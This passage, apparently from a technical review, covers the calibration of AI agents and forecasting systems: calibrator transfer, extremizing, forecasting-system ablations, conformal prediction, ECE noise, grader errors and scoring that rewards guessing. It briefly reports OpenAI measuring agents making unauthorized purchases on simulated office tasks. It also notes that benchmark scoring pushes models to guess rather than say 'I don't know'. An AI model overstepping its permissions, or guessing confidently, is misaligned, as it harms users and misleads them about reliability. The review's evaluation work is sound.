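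The method's results on the other two benchmarks are stronger. By the same rough estimate, a constant forecaster would have a Brier score of about 0.18 on SimpleQA and 0.23 on GPQA, compared with 0.140 and 0.213 for the method. The features therefore contain evidence about whether individual answers are correct, and more of it when the agent succeeds reasonably often.

### Moving a calibrator to new tasks

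An operator would like to fit a calibrator once and use it on every kind of task. Zhang and colleagues tried this by training a calibrator on one benchmark and testing it on another. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE: transferred | ECE: fitted on the target | AUROC: transferred | AUROC: fitted on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
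| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

In the last row, the transferred calibrator ranks answers exactly as well as one fitted on the exam itself, but its probabilities are about 50 points off. Presumably it was fitted on a test where the agent is usually right, so its probabilities stayed too high on the exam. An operator could keep the weights and refit only the constant $b$. About 40 labelled runs are enough to estimate a 10% success rate with a standard error of five points, far fewer than are needed to fit 48 weights.

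They also trained a general calibrator on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, which it had not seen. The general calibrator's ECE was 0.118, lower than the 0.142 of a calibrator fitted on GAIA itself. But its Brier score was 0.245, and always saying 50% would have scored 0.25, so their description of it as a plug-and-play foundation for reliable agents seems premature.

On the seven training benchmarks pooled, the features reached an AUROC of 0.843, higher than on any single benchmark. The five structural features, which only count steps and tokens, reached 0.783. Much of this performance probably comes from telling the benchmarks apart, since a long run is more likely to come from a hard one. That would help an operator whose users bring a mix of easy and hard tasks more than one whose users bring similar tasks.

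The method needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with models such as Claude whose interfaces don't return them. An operator could fit the same kind of regression using stated confidence, the number of searches and the length of the run, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Why an average of good forecasts is too cautious

Several forecasts together can contain more information than any one of them, but averaging them loses some of it. As with the pairs of debating models, two independent forecasts of 80% can together justify a forecast of 94%, but their average is still 80%.

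The same problem arises for any two calibrated forecasts $p_1$ and $p_2$ that sometimes differ. Let $q$ be their average and $y$ the outcome, 1 or 0. If a forecast is calibrated, the line that best predicts the outcome from it has a slope of exactly 1. For the average, the slope is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(q, y)}{\text{Var}(q)} = 1 + \frac{\text{Var}(p_1 - p_2)}{4\,\text{Var}(q)}.$$

This follows because the covariance of a calibrated forecast with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance. A slope above 1 means the outcomes are more extreme than the forecasts, so the average is underconfident. If two forecasters each forecast either 80% or 20%, and their errors are independent, the slope is 1.47 and the average has an ECE of about 0.10, although each forecaster alone has an ECE of 0.

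The statisticians Ranjan and Gneiting proved the general result in 2010, and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, repeats the warning. The result also applies to forecasts of quantities. In an example with three forecasters from *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), the pooled forecast has an average variance of about 4.2, but the squared error of its mean averages 2.8, so the ranges it gives are too wide.

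Forecasters correct for this by pushing the average away from 50%, which they call extremizing. One common formula averages the log-odds of $n$ forecasts and multiplies the result by a constant $d$:

$$\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The right value of $d$ is $n$ if the event has an even chance beforehand and the forecasts rest on independent evidence, and 1 if the forecasts all rest on the same evidence. Real forecasts fall between these two cases. Alur and colleagues point out that the formula is Platt scaling without the added constant, applied to the average log-odds, so an operator can fit $d$ to past results.

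*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes another repair, which passes the ordinary average through the cumulative beta distribution, a curve with two fitted parameters. When both parameters are 1, the curve does not change the average. When both are 3, it turns 80% into 94%.

Extremizing makes calibration worse if the forecasts are already overconfident. Alur and colleagues multiply log-odds by $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73, which turns 80% into 92%. The same rule would raise the 73% estimate from the coding agent at the start of this section to 85%, although the agent solves only 35% of its tasks. Plain averaging can help overconfident forecasters, as *Forecast combinations* notes, because their errors differ in direction and partly cancel. But if two forecasters both say 95% after reading the same misleading article, the average is also 95%.

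Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, defines diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than a wide spread of estimates. Language models may have too little diversity in this sense. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast the results of 104 football matches. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546 (each match had three possible results, which makes the scores larger). Averaging the seven models' forecasts improved on the typical model's score by only 0.0047, because the models mostly agreed.

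The same question arises within a single forecast when an agent combines several pieces of evidence. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) has the agent check whether the pieces are independent before combining them as odds. In a test with GPT-5.4 on only 37 events, this method scored better than adding and subtracting percentage points.

### What each part of a forecasting system contributes

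Forecasting systems are a good test of how much a scaffold can improve on its model, because they report probabilities that can later be checked against outcomes. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system built around GPT-4. The system searched for news, summarized the most relevant articles, made six forecasts, dropped the extremes and averaged the rest. Three of the six came from a version of GPT-4 fine-tuned on forecasts that had beaten the human crowd on past questions. The table gives Brier scores on 914 questions.

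| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.179 |
| Without fine-tuning | 0.186 |
| Without fine-tuning or news | 0.206 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |

The underlying models were poorly calibrated when asked directly, but the full system was well calibrated without any recalibration step, and isotonic regression didn't improve it. Halawi and colleagues credit fine-tuning and averaging. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the improvement can't all be due to the scaffold. To prevent overconfidence, they also removed any training forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's. The remaining error was mostly underconfidence. When the system gave probabilities near 0% or 100%, the outcomes were even more predictable than those probabilities implied.

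The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, searches more and applies an explicit correction. Ten agents running on o3 research each question separately. A supervisor agent then reads their reasoning and runs further searches to settle any disagreements. It replaces the agents' average forecast only when it is highly confident in its revision. Platt scaling with the fixed multiplier of $\sqrt{3}$ then produces the final forecast. The table shows how the Brier score on the 498 questions changed as Alur and colleagues added each part.

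| Part added | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.1230 | 0.1140 | 0.0090 |
| Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 | 0.0042 |
| Supervisor | 0.1140 | 0.1125 | 0.0015 |
| Platt scaling | 0.1140 | 0.1076 | 0.0064 |

Search helped most, and its benefit can be much larger than this. On 64 prediction markets that were still open when the system made its forecasts, the Brier score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. Platt scaling, which takes almost no computation, helped second most. It doesn't change the ranking of the forecasts, so it helps only by improving calibration.

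The supervisor's contribution is uncertain. The full system and Platt scaling of the plain average both scored 0.1076, so the ablations don't show any gain from the supervisor after recalibration. Two simpler supervisors did worse than the plain average. One had to pick the best of the ten forecasts and scored 0.1191, so choosing a single forecast lost most of the benefit of having ten.

Alur and colleagues attribute the need for Platt scaling to hedging, which they trace to training on human preferences. In one example, o3's reasoning put the chance that a swimming record would last through a given week above 99%, but o3 then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. But an average of ten forecasts would tend to be too cautious even if no single forecast were. Alur and colleagues corrected only combined forecasts, so their experiment can't separate the two causes. Not all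 language models hedge. The forecasting model in the temperature experiments was overconfident at every setting, so an operator needs to measure whether a system is overconfident or underconfident before choosing a multiplier.

More recent systems use similar parts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) runs Gemini 3.1 Pro five times on each question and averages the log-odds. For ForecastBench, a continually updated set of forecasting questions, it also fits a separate Platt curve to the averaged forecasts for each source of questions. This is a modest form of multicalibration, since a single curve could be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for every source.

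The best systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is fair. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested on ForecastBench did worse on market questions than they would have by copying the market price they had been given.

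A forecasting system that is less accurate than a market can still improve on the market's forecast when the two are averaged. On a harder set of market questions, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.126, and the market had 0.111. A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster, scored 0.106.

Adding more forecasters does not always improve a team's forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of bots with ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a difference well within chance. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. These contests measure accuracy and calibration together, so they don't show how much of the bots' progress comes from each.

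### Sets of answers with a guaranteed success rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time, rather than attaching a probability to one answer. Nguyen and colleagues got their count of answer options in the retrieval experiments from such sets.

The operator scores how badly an answer fits, for example as 1 minus the system's confidence in it. They compute this score for the right answer in each of $n$ past cases and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To have a 90% chance of returning the right answer, they set the threshold at the score in position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up. In a new case, the system returns every candidate answer that scores no higher than the threshold. With 99 past cases, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the new case is like the old ones, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the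 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

The argument holds even if the confidence figures are poor, though the sets will then be larger and less useful. The method also works for ranges. The 80% intervals that Cole and colleagues' agents gave for their own scores were too narrow. An operator could work out how much wider past intervals needed to be to contain 80% of the results, then widen new ones by the same amount.

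The guarantee holds only on average, not for each kind of question. A system could meet a 90% target by including the right answer for 98% of easy questions and 82% of hard ones. Open-ended tasks pose another problem, because if an agent samples ten answers and all are wrong, no set chosen from them can contain the right one.

The guarantee also requires the new case to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the cases was equally likely. The steps of a single run don't meet this condition, because each depends on the ones before it, so the operator has to treat a whole run as one case. Whole runs also stop being exchangeable when the operator changes the model, the prompt or the search index, or when users start bringing different tasks. If a router started sending the easy questions in the example above elsewhere, the system's sets would include the right answer only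 82% of the time, and the operator couldn't tell from the sets alone. Platt scaling and isotonic regression have the same weakness, so after such a change the operator needs new labelled runs whichever method they use.

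## How should a deployed system's calibration be tested?

The simplest test compares a system's reported confidence with its results on tasks whose outcomes are known. This can show that the system is miscalibrated, but not which part is responsible. To find that out, an operator can run the same tasks through a series of versions of the system, each with one more layer than the last.

### Adding one layer at a time

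The first version would be the bare model, answering each question once. Later versions would add the product's prompt and sampling settings, then retrieval, other tools, the agent loop, the choice among several drafts and finally any recalibration. The operator would ask every version an identically worded confidence question after its final answer, and grade all versions by the same rule. If the bare model can't do the tasks at all, the series should start with the simplest version that sometimes succeeds.

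Suppose three versions of a system give these results.

| Version | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| With search | 65% | 77% | 12 points |
| With search, best of eight drafts | 70% | 90% | 20 points |

Search made the system less overconfident, but selection cancelled the improvement. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would wrongly conclude that the scaffold had no effect on calibration.

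The operator should also report ECE, the Brier score and AUROC for each version, since recalibration can usually reverse a rise in ECE but not a fall in AUROC.

A layer's effect can depend on which layers are already there. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor, for example, helped before Platt scaling but not after it. The operator should also test the full system with each layer removed in turn, and treat a layer's effect as uncertain if removing it and adding it give conflicting results.

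Every version attempts the same tasks, so the operator can compare them task by task, which gives narrower confidence intervals. Suppose retrieval improves the Brier score by 0.03 on 400 tasks, and each version's scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 0.25. Treating the two runs as separate samples gives a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.065. If the task-by-task differences have a standard deviation of 0.20, the paired interval is 0.01 to 0.05, which excludes zero.

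ECE and AUROC have no per-task scores, so the operator needs a bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between two versions. The operator draws tasks at random with replacement, keeping both versions' results for each task together, and recalculates the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the 95% confidence interval.

### Comparisons that change several things at once

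Published results rarely isolate a layer in this way. A typical study compares a bare model's ECE on trivia with an agent's ECE on software tasks, so the model, the tasks and the scaffold all differ. The comparison of search and code tools had the same problem, and its main measure covered only confidence on wrong answers.

The scaffold, the program that connects a model to a test, can by itself greatly change the result. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes two scores that ARC Prize gave the model on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 63% with one scaffold and 99% with another. If these scores were success rates, a system that always reported 80% confidence would be overconfident by 17 points with the first scaffold and underconfident by 19 points with the second.

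*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on each of two benchmarks, using the same scaffold for every model within a benchmark but a different scaffold for each benchmark. The models can therefore be compared within a benchmark, but any difference between the benchmarks could come from either the tasks or the scaffold.

### How much calibration error arises by chance?

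A perfectly calibrated system will almost never have an ECE of zero on a finite test. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts, ten each at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, and every forecast is exactly the true chance of success. Of the ten tasks at 65%, six or seven should succeed, but five or eight successes would be unsurprising. On average, the observed rate in that bin differs from 65% by about 12 percentage points.

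ECE takes the absolute value of each miss, so misses in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling out. Averaged over all ten bins, the expected ECE is 0.10, and in most tests of this size it falls between 0.06 and 0.15. For $N$ tasks spread evenly over $M$ bins, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated forecaster is about

$$0.31\sqrt{\frac{M}{N}}.$$

| Tasks, in ten bins | Expected ECE with perfect calibration |
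|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 |

This error also penalizes informative forecasts. A second forecaster who said 50% for all of the same 100 tasks would fill only one bin and have an expected ECE of about 0.03. The first forecaster's expected ECE would be three times as high, despite a much better Brier score (0.17 against 0.25).

When a system is overconfident in every bin, the gaps between its confidence and its accuracy mostly have the same sign, so chance adds little to the ECE. The standard review's ECEs of 0.37 to 0.66 in the 100-task coding study are therefore good evidence of overconfidence. But 100 tasks are too few to show that a recalibrated agent's confidence is accurate to within a few percentage points, or that a method with an ECE of 0.07 is better than one with an ECE of 0.10.

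Several other measures help:

- Mean confidence minus accuracy has no upward bias, though on 100 tasks its standard error is still four or five points.
- The Brier score has no such bias either, and works well for paired comparisons.
- A simulation can show how much ECE to expect by chance. The operator keeps the reported confidences, draws random outcomes as if each were exactly right, and calculates ECE many times.

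Squared gaps also allow a direct correction. If a bin has $n$ tasks, accuracy $a$ and confidence $c$, then

$$(a-c)^2 - \frac{a(1-a)}{n-1}$$

equals the true squared gap on average. With eight successes in ten tasks at 65%, the squared gap is 0.0225 and the correction is 0.0178, so most of the apparent error is what chance would produce.

Another common suggestion is to give every bin the same number of answers. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for models that answer questions about medical images, because their confidences cluster near 100% and leave most equal-width bins almost empty. For stated confidence on open-ended questions, Platt scaling lowered the measured calibration error from 0.419 to 0.042 with equal-width bins, but only from 0.418 to 0.100 with bins holding equal numbers of answers.

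The two measures agreed before the correction but differed by more than a factor of two after it. Chance may explain part of the difference. Recalibrated confidences often lie close together, so they fill only a few equal-width bins, while the other method puts an equal number of predictions in every bin and picks up noise in each. This avoids nearly empty bins but still requires a large sample.

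Agreement confidence adds more noise because it is estimated from a limited number of samples. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error in ECE. The bound grows with the share of questions whose true confidence lies near the edge of a bin, where a small estimation error can move a question into the neighboring bin.

### Does an agent's confidence predict its success?

Rabanser and colleagues tested models from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 GAIA tasks and 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Each agent tried every task five times and rated its confidence after finishing.

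Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Some of the gain in calibration may reflect higher accuracy, which would also explain why discrimination didn't improve with it.

The τ-bench results are noisy. A calibrated agent with confidences spread over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.20 by chance on 26 tasks. If it succeeded on 20 of them, its AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.12. Repeating each task five times helps less than it seems, because attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. If $N$ tasks have $K$ runs each, and the outcomes of runs on the same task have a correlation of $\rho$, they contain about as much information as

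$$\frac{NK}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. With a correlation of 0.6, the 130 runs count as about 38.

The AUROC formula printed by Rabanser and colleagues also gives no credit for ties, so an agent that always states 95% confidence would score 0 instead of 0.5. If they calculated AUROC exactly this way, models that often repeat the same round number would look worse at discrimination than they are.

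### When the success label is wrong

Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When they compared results on the full and reduced sets, calibration improved more than any other measure on the reduced set. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

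Wrong labels can even create a false difference between two versions of a system graded in the same way. Let $a$ be the true accuracy, $e_1$ the share of successes that the grader marks as failures, and $e_0$ the share of failures that it marks as successes. The measured accuracy is

$$m = a(1-e_1) + (1-a)e_0.$$

Suppose both error rates are 10%, and search raises both accuracy and mean confidence from 50% to 70%, so the system is calibrated on average with and without search. Measured accuracy rises only from 50% to 66%, so search appears to have made the system four points overconfident.

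An operator can have experts recheck a random sample of the grader's decisions, then use the results to estimate the two error rates and solve for $a$. In the example, (0.66 − 0.10) / 0.80 gives the true 70%. This doesn't work if the error rates differ between versions, as they might if a language-model grader is more likely to accept a wrong answer when it is long and has citations. The recheck should therefore cover every version and every level of confidence.

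Incomplete software tests usually err in the other direction, because wrong programs pass them. If the system also uses those tests to choose among drafts, every program it accepts will count as a success, and a confidence of 100% will look perfectly calibrated. The evaluator needs tests that the system never sees.

### Updates and real requests

A calibration result applies to the system as it was on the day of the test. An operator can rerun a fixed set of tasks whenever the model, prompt or search index changes. By keeping a frozen copy of the old index, the operator can change one of these at a time. If the developer replaces the model behind an interface without notice, the operator can detect the change only by rerunning the tasks regularly.

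Fixed tasks can't reveal a change in what users ask, so the operator also needs a fresh sample of real requests. Detecting a small drop in accuracy takes many graded answers. If answers given with 80% confidence are now right only 70% of the time, the operator needs about 140 graded answers at that confidence level to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If they are right 75% of the time, the operator needs about 530.

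A benchmark task usually has a clear instruction and a known answer, while a real request may be vague and may need an expert to grade it. User complaints are a poor substitute for grading because people report only the errors they notice, which leaves out the most convincing ones. Grading a random sample of requests avoids this problem but covers few requests of any rare type. If legal questions are 2% of requests, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten. The operator can instead grade 100 legal questions and give them a weight of 2% in the overall figure.

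### What do developers publish?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the reports on nine recent models, though they note that GPT-4's earlier technical report did include them. More recent documents from the largest developers contain some related measures.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a test of factual errors in which Mythos 5.1 answered questions without web search. The score was the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and declining to answer counted as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5, which declined more often and gave fewer right and fewer wrong answers.

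This score describes the bare model, whereas many people use Claude with search. It also doesn't measure calibration, because a score of 0.57 could mean 57% right answers and no wrong ones, or 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic repeats part of its behaviour tests with the safety classifiers on and with some conversations passing to other models, as happens in the product. It could test factual answers the same way.

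OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests for factual errors using ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a mistake. It measures how often a model makes any error and how often it repeats the reported one, but doesn't compare either with the model's confidence. OpenAI warns that error rates are much higher in these conversations than in ordinary use, and that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable because its graders and test data change.

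OpenAI also tests models on tasks that need search while the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran this test without the standard instructions used in its own products, so the result applies to the models themselves, not to ChatGPT.

OpenAI does report the effect of a single layer for one safety measure. It counted harmful outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases, on simulated office tasks with and without a policy telling the model when to ask for approval. The policy reduced the rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. A similar table for calibration would be just as easy to publish, and it would need updating with each release because a layer's effect can differ between models.

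Google has published less than Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Werth's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*. When Mashable asked about the missing hallucination rates, a spokesperson said that improving factual accuracy was an ongoing scientific effort. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, lists products including the Gemini app, Google's AI Mode and an interface for developers. These run the model in different scaffolds, so a good calibration figure for the model wouldn't necessarily apply to all of them.

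### Should benchmarks score calibration?

Developers might publish more about calibration if the main benchmarks measured it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that current scoring encourages models to guess. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, nine give no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know". Adding search doesn't remove this incentive, because a system still gains by guessing when its search fails.

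They propose adding a confidence target $t$ to each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%. Anthropic's net score uses the same penalty as the 50% target.

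Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds a given target. An evaluator can check this without asking for a probability, by running the same questions with different targets. Suppose a system answers 80 questions at a target of 50% and gets 66 right, and answers 60 of them at 75% and gets 54 right. Of the 20 answers it withheld at the higher target, 12 were right, and that rate of 60% is between the two targets, as behavioural calibration requires.

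Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would keep existing scores and add a separate calibration column to benchmark results. They also want reviewers to treat missing calibration figures as a flaw in a paper's methods. The two proposals are compatible, but a separate column has the advantage of showing whether a model improved because it got more answers right or because it guessed less. The column should include the Brier score and AUROC as well as ECE, because ECE alone is easy to game.

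One objection to penalties for wrong answers is that their right size depends on the use, since a wrong drug dose does more harm than a wrong film title. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but argue that an explicit target, even an arbitrary one, at least makes the grading fair. They also acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories for a long answer with several claims. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense agree that confidence and correctness are still poorly defined for open-ended text, but argue that this is no reason to delay reporting calibration where answers are easy to grade.

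Penalties also depend on accurate graders. Suppose the target is 50%, but a language-model grader accepts 20% of wrong answers. A wrong answer then loses 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 37.5%. Training against such a grader would reward more guessing than the instructions allow.

A more serious limitation is that users rarely state a confidence target. A model could learn to follow the benchmark's instructions perfectly and still guess when a user asks an ordinary question. To find out whether it does, an evaluator would have to remove the instructions and check how often the product's default answers are right and how confident they sound.
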